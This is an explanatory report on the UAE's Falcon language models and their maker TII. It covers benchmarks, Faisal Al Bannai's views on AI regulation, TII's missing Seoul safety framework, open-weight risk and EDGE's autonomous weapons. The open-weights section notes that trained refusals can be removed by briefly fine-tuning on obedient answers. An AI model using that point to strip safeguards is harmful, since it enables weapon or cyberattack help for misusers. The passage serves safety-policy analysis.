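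Falcon did not keep its lead. Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals* reported that by April 2025 no Falcon model was in the leaderboard's top 500, and that Falcon had far fewer users than Meta's models. The ranking somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the list was full of variants that outsiders had made from a few popular models. However, the scarcity of Falcon variants near the top also suggests that developers preferred to build on other models.

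### The turn to small models

Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that a large model to rival OpenAI's GPT-4o was under way, but it does not seem to have appeared. The largest Falcon language model since then is Falcon-H1-34B, less than a fifth the size of Falcon 180B. By May 2025 Al Bannai was arguing against scale for its own sake. Hacid made the same argument about Arabic in the Technology Innovation Institute's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, where he credited better data and wider dialect coverage.

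The change to smaller models makes practical sense. Malartic and colleagues designed Falcon 2 to run on a single chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, and reported that it did better than Falcon 40B. Falcon-H1-34B takes up about 67 gigabytes, so it fits on one large data-centre chip instead of the eight that Falcon 180B needs, which a ministry in Belgrade or Tashkent could afford. Small models are also much more useful to countries that want to run AI on their own machines, the customers Al Bannai says he has in mind.

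Small models can still take a lot of computation to train, though. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. By that estimate, Falcon 2 took about a tenth of the computation of Falcon 180B, but Falcon-H1-34B took nearly as much as Falcon 180B because TII trained it on five times as much text. TII was still doing large training runs, but the leading companies had increased their computing budgets many times over. Limited access to chips and money therefore probably had as much to do with the lack of a GPT-4o rival as any preference for small models.

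*Falcon-H1* reports that the 34B model rivals or beats models of up to about twice its size, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and that the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, performs like a typical 7B model from 2024. These are TII's own measurements, and one comparison favors Falcon because the launch post tested Qwen3-32B, a Chinese competitor, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. TII had a fair reason, since Falcon-H1 had no special training in reasoning, but a customer using Qwen3 would have switched reasoning on.

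TII dealt with this weakness in January 2026. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, took the 7B version of Falcon-H1 and trained it to reason in two stages:

1. The model studied about 3.1 million examples, many of them with long worked solutions that a separate "teacher" model had written. The team found that one teacher worked better than several, probably because different styles of reasoning confused the model. This stage ran on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
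2. The model then practised by reinforcement learning, which means that it attempted problems and training strengthened whatever had led to good answers.

Chaabane and colleagues report that Falcon-H1R matched or beat reasoning models two to seven times larger. It scored 83.1 per cent, or about 25 of 30 questions, on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. It scored 68.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 36.3 per cent on AMO-Bench, a harder mathematics test. When it attempted each problem hundreds of times, discarded low-confidence attempts and combined the rest, its AIME score rose to 96.7 per cent. This method takes far more computing per question, which partly cancels the computing saved by using a small model.

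Chaabane and colleagues credit the first stage of training with most of the improvement, so much of Falcon-H1R's skill comes from whichever model wrote the solutions. This is a common and sensible way to train a small model, but it complicates the idea that a small country can catch up through clever engineering alone, because someone must first build the model that writes the solutions.

Falcon is still well behind the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Those models are many times larger, and they answer almost every question correctly in competitions such as AIME, so these tests no longer distinguish between them. TII mostly compares Falcon with small and medium-sized models. For example, it compares Falcon-H1R with an 8B version of DeepSeek's model, not the full-size one. If American suppliers cut off the UAE, a large model downloaded from another developer would be a better general-purpose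 replacement than Falcon.

TII has also moved into narrower tasks, where model size matters less. *Falcon Perception* (2026) tested a model that finds and outlines objects in a picture from a written description. The model averaged 68.0 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The paper includes pictures in which Falcon separates objects more cleanly than Meta's SAM 3, especially when the description involves position or written text. But developers naturally pick good examples, so the pictures are weaker evidence than the scores.

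### Arabic and the Emirati dialect

Falcon, the UAE's best-known AI model, had no version built for Arabic in its first two years. TII trained the early Falcon models mostly on English and other European languages, and the 7B version of Falcon 3 supported English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, according to NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*. In May 2025, Al Bannai said he was proud to "finally bring Arabic to Falcon", according to The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*. He called Falcon Arabic the best-performing language model in the Arab world.

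The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) has better evidence for the successor, Falcon-H1-Arabic. Its *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes three models trained on around 300 billion tokens, an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and multilingual text. On the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests, the 3B model scored about 62 per cent, the 7B model 71.7 per cent and the 34B model about 75 per cent, beating Llama 3.3 70B. TII ran the tests itself using different software from the leaderboard's, but says this usually changes a score by less than one point.

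The models remained weak on dialects. On AraDice, which tests Egyptian and Levantine Arabic as well as regional culture, the 7B model scored in the mid-50s, while the 34B model, almost five times larger, scored around 53. This result supports Al Bannai's view of scale, at least for dialects, where the shortage is of written examples rather than computing power.

TII built Falcon-Emirati to fill that gap for its own country. It started from Falcon-H1-Arabic and added authentic Emirati material, texts in standard Arabic about local heritage, and artificial examples based on resources designed for the dialect. The model scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of everyday expressions, figurative speech, heritage and poetry. Al Bayan reported that it beat every open-source model in the evaluation. TII released it alongside Falcon-ASR, a speech recogniser with 1.6 billion parameters that did better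 on Emirati speech than a 30-billion-parameter model.

The Alyah score calls for some caution because TII also wrote the test, as Technology Innovation Institute's *Alyah* explains. The test was clearly needed, since a model can handle formal news articles and still misunderstand a local greeting. But an institute that both designs the questions and trains the model is likely to have the same idea of what matters in each, even if it keeps the questions out of the training data. The reported comparison also covers only open-source models, so it does not show whether Falcon-Emirati understands the dialect better than the OpenAI models that Abu Dhabi's agencies are now adopting.

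Falcon also has a competitor in the UAE. Less than three weeks after the launch of Falcon-Emirati, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the release of Jais 3, an Arabic model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Inception42. Inception42 is a G42 subsidiary that is helping OpenAI expand in the UAE. The Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries, so its potential market is much wider than that of a model for Emirati speech. An Emirati ministry choosing between Falcon, Jais and OpenAI would learn more from an independent test than from one written by any of the developers.

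## Al Bannai on AI regulation and safety, and his institute's record

Al Bannai has said far more about who should control AI than about what could go wrong with it. According to CXO Insight Middle East, when he announced the Falcon Foundation in February 2024, he said that such initiatives steer AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility". Neither is a safeguard in itself, though transparency can help outsiders find a model's faults. Accessibility lets more people use the model, for good or harmful purposes.

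His main worry is concentrated power. He told Thomas in 2024 that AI "should not be controlled by the few". At TII's open-source summit in November 2024, he said that the owner of a closed model controls even the data its customers give it, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *TII inaugurates open-source AI Summit with critical discussions* (2024). Many people who study the dangers of AI share his worry, but he did not discuss how publishing a model also lets more people misuse it.

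### His remarks on regulation

Al Bannai made his fullest known remarks on regulation on May 5, 2025, at a summit in Abu Dhabi on governing new technologies. ATRC hosted it with the UAE's public prosecutors, according to Zawya (2025). Cabral (2025), in *Governments urged to keep up with new tech*, reports that he described a "big dilemma" in which governments want to speed up experiments with AI, "and yet that must come with ethical considerations". He asked whether they should apply the brakes until they had high assurance that a technology would work, and left the question open. But he said it seemed "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on" and called overregulation "a bit challenging" because rules that reach too far could have unintended results.

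Other Emirati officials and TII staff have sounded more comfortable with rules. Hamad Al Shamsi, the attorney general, told the same summit that "we have to lead technology, not be led by technology". Mérouane Debbah, a senior scientific adviser at TII, saw "great promise" in the European Union's AI legislation in a commentary soon after Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Al Bannai was also a delegate at a 2024 round table on responsible AI, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Yann LeCun of Meta and Ray Johnson, then TII's chief executive. The UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025) summarises the discussion but attributes no remark to him. The delegates wanted a global ethical code, ideally under a body such as the United Nations. They thought heavy-handed regulation would drive developers to the countries with the fewest rules, and recommended publishing AI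 as open source "wherever and whenever possible".

According to the summary, the delegates consistently said that there was "nothing to fear from AI" because it had little ability to deal with the real world. Some said that language models could not reason or plan. This reassurance is now much less convincing, since even TII's small Falcon-H1R works through competition mathematics step by step, and much larger models carry out long tasks on their own. Al Bannai may not have agreed with everything in the summary, but its advice on open source is close to his own.

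Al Bannai wants ethical limits on AI, doubts that governments can slow it down and is wary of strict rules, but he does not seem to have backed any particular law, regulator or treaty. In the remarks above, he does not mention catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. He speaks at many conferences and may have discussed both elsewhere. In January 2026 Najwa Aaraj, Johnson's successor at TII, spoke of guiding the "responsible and impactful adoption" of new technologies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’*.

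### The Seoul commitments

TII has made more definite promises than Al Bannai has. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, together with 15 other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and G42. The commitments are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the signatory had to:

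1. set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable, and give specific examples;
2. explain how it would check whether a model had crossed a threshold or was getting close;
3. describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold;
4. say what it would do if they failed. In the extreme case, it must not develop or release the model at all.

For example, a developer might decide that none of its models may give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for this ability before release. If a model could give such help, the developer would add safeguards and test again. If no safeguard worked, it would not release the model.

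TII's signature settled, for its own models, the question that Al Bannai left open a year later. He was talking about governments, which find it hard to slow a whole industry, but TII can hold back a Falcon model without anyone's permission.

TII missed the Paris deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks these frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named TII among six signatories that had not published one. The others included France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies had signed since Seoul, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. G42, also based in Abu Dhabi, was one of the 12, so being in the UAE did not prevent publication. TII may have published a framework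 since then, but in November 2026 METR no longer listed the signatories without one.

TII's best excuse is that the commitments may not apply to Falcon. They cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. By the Paris deadline, TII was building models of 10 billion parameters or fewer, which were far below that level.

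However, TII knew the definition when it signed. Its researchers had recently ranked Falcon 180B among the world's three best language models, and a few months later Al Bannai told TIME that a rival to GPT-4o was in development. If TII wants credit for competing at the frontier, it can't easily say that promises about the frontier don't apply to it. METR has also written a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, which TII could easily have adapted.

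A safety framework alone would not have made Falcon safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of 12 frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. It calculated that a developer that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* likewise concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". TII's failure to publish a framework may therefore have made little difference to actual safety, but even a weak one would give outsiders something to hold TII to when it releases its next model.

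Outside checks matter more for TII than for most signatories because the state owns it. The signatories agreed to consult trusted parties on their thresholds, including their home governments where appropriate, and to share with them details too sensitive to publish. OpenAI and Mistral are at least separate from their governments, but a private report from TII to its home government could well go to Al Bannai himself.

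Hakim Hacid, TII's chief researcher, told Rest of World that the institute trains its models on human feedback, removes harmful content and works with international safety organisations. Johnson said in Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The measures Hacid described are sensible and common in the industry, but they mostly reduce everyday problems such as offensive answers. They don't replace testing whether a determined user could get the models to help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

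### Whether open weights are dangerous

The Seoul commitments are harder to keep for a developer that publishes its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model when a problem appears. TII can do all of this on Falcon Chat, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

TII also cannot rely on the refusals that developers train into their models. Training stores the tendency to refuse in the model's parameters, so anyone who has them can train the model a little further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing than the original training. TII should therefore judge a new Falcon model by what it could do with its safeguards removed.

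Defenders of open models reply that publishing them also makes AI safer. IBM's research director argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* (2024) that openness brings more scrutiny from the technical community. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, told TII's open-source summit that the long-term benefits outweigh the risks. The delegates at the 2024 round table pointed to Linux, which has become reliable without strict regulation.

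The comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks, because nobody can find mistakes by reading a model's billions of parameters as a programmer can by reading Linux code. Linux users also have good reason to install the corrections that programmers send out, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model will not install a safer version. Falcon allows less scrutiny than the argument assumes, since outsiders do not have most of the training data and cannot check whether it contained dangerous material.

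A defence based on marginal risk suits Falcon much better. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other models. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Brew (2024) that a US government report on open models had taken this approach. The report recognised many benefits and recommended monitoring the risks for now.

Releasing Falcon probably adds very little risk today, because anyone planning a cyberattack can download a much stronger model from another developer. This argument was weaker in September 2023, when Falcon 180B was probably the best open model available, although even that model was weak by current standards.

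But this defence works only because Falcon is behind the leading models. Al Bannai wants countries to have a good alternative to the large companies' products, and the closer Falcon came to being one, the more danger it could add. A Falcon that could replace the leading American models would need the kind of testing that TII promised in Seoul. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers still have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes choosing among several levels of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. Under such a scheme, TII could keep publishing its current models but would have to justify releasing a much stronger one.

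TII's acceptable-use policy does little to prevent misuse. TII can threaten to sue a company that openly breaks it, and a cloud provider that hosts Falcon may cut off a customer who does. Neither works against someone who runs the model privately, because TII cannot see what they do with it. The policy therefore mostly restrains businesses with a reputation to protect, which were already unlikely to build weapons or run scams. Falcon 40B's Apache licence does not include even this restriction.

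Governments are a harder case because if a foreign ministry used Falcon to monitor its critics, TII would have to accuse a customer that Abu Dhabi had courted.

### Weapons and human control

Al Bannai also chairs EDGE, so his attitude to safety matters for weapons as well as chatbots. The Seoul commitments do not apply to EDGE's weapons, because they cover only general-purpose AI and EDGE did not sign them.

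The main dispute about autonomous weapons is how much a person has to decide. A soldier might approve every strike, or supervise a weapon that attacks by itself unless someone stops it. With still more autonomy, people would choose only the area and type of target, and the weapon would select and attack individual targets.

Al Bannai has long favoured more autonomy in military systems. In 2019 he told Warner, in *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology*, that EDGE was "investing heavily" in it for drones, cars and ships. He said armies need much greater accuracy because militants hide among civilians, and that this accuracy would reduce casualties. He later wrote in The National's *What the defence sector can learn from commercial R&D* that the question was not whether but "where do we become more autonomous?" He argued that autonomous systems would spare soldiers the most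 dangerous missions and, over time, cost less than training soldiers, paying them and caring for them as veterans.

EDGE followed this plan. By November 2021 AI was "a part of every product", Al Bannai told Defense News (2021), and an EDGE subsidiary was about to unveil drones that fly in swarms. By January 2024 at least 70 of the group's roughly 160 products involved autonomous systems, according to The National (2024). That week an EDGE company announced a contract for 20 robotic combat vehicles and 40 unmanned ground vehicles.

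The argument from accuracy is reasonable but limited. A precise weapon can spare people nearby, but only if the target is the right one, and a machine that misidentifies a target will hit the wrong person however accurate it is. The savings Al Bannai describes may also make it easier for a government to start a fight, since it would risk fewer of its own soldiers and spend less on each mission.

Al Bannai has said little about who should decide to attack. In November 2024 he publicly discussed the ethics of military AI with Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the American weapons developer Anduril. Al Khawaldeh (2024) reports in *Experts discuss ethics of new tech in defence strategy* that Al Bannai thought people often used technology for the wrong purposes, and that how to use it was ultimately our choice. He called EDGE "an advanced tech company that happens to be in the defence sector" and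 said the group had used its autonomous technology to plant date palms.

Ahmed Al Khoori, an EDGE executive, said in January 2024 that autonomous systems must carry out their missions "in an ethical form", but he did not say what that meant in practice. Al Bannai discussed a possible red line for drones on Warner's podcast *Edge CEO Faisal Al Bannai on building a 21st century defence company*, but neither he nor EDGE seems to have said in print that a person must approve each attack.

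For exported weapons, "our choice" means the buyer's choice. Al Bannai told Defense News in 2021 that EDGE had completed more than 20 international sales, but he would not name the customers. At DarkMatter, he had similarly left the ethics of surveillance to the government agencies that bought it. But a weapons maker can refuse a sale or build a drone that will not fire without a person's approval.
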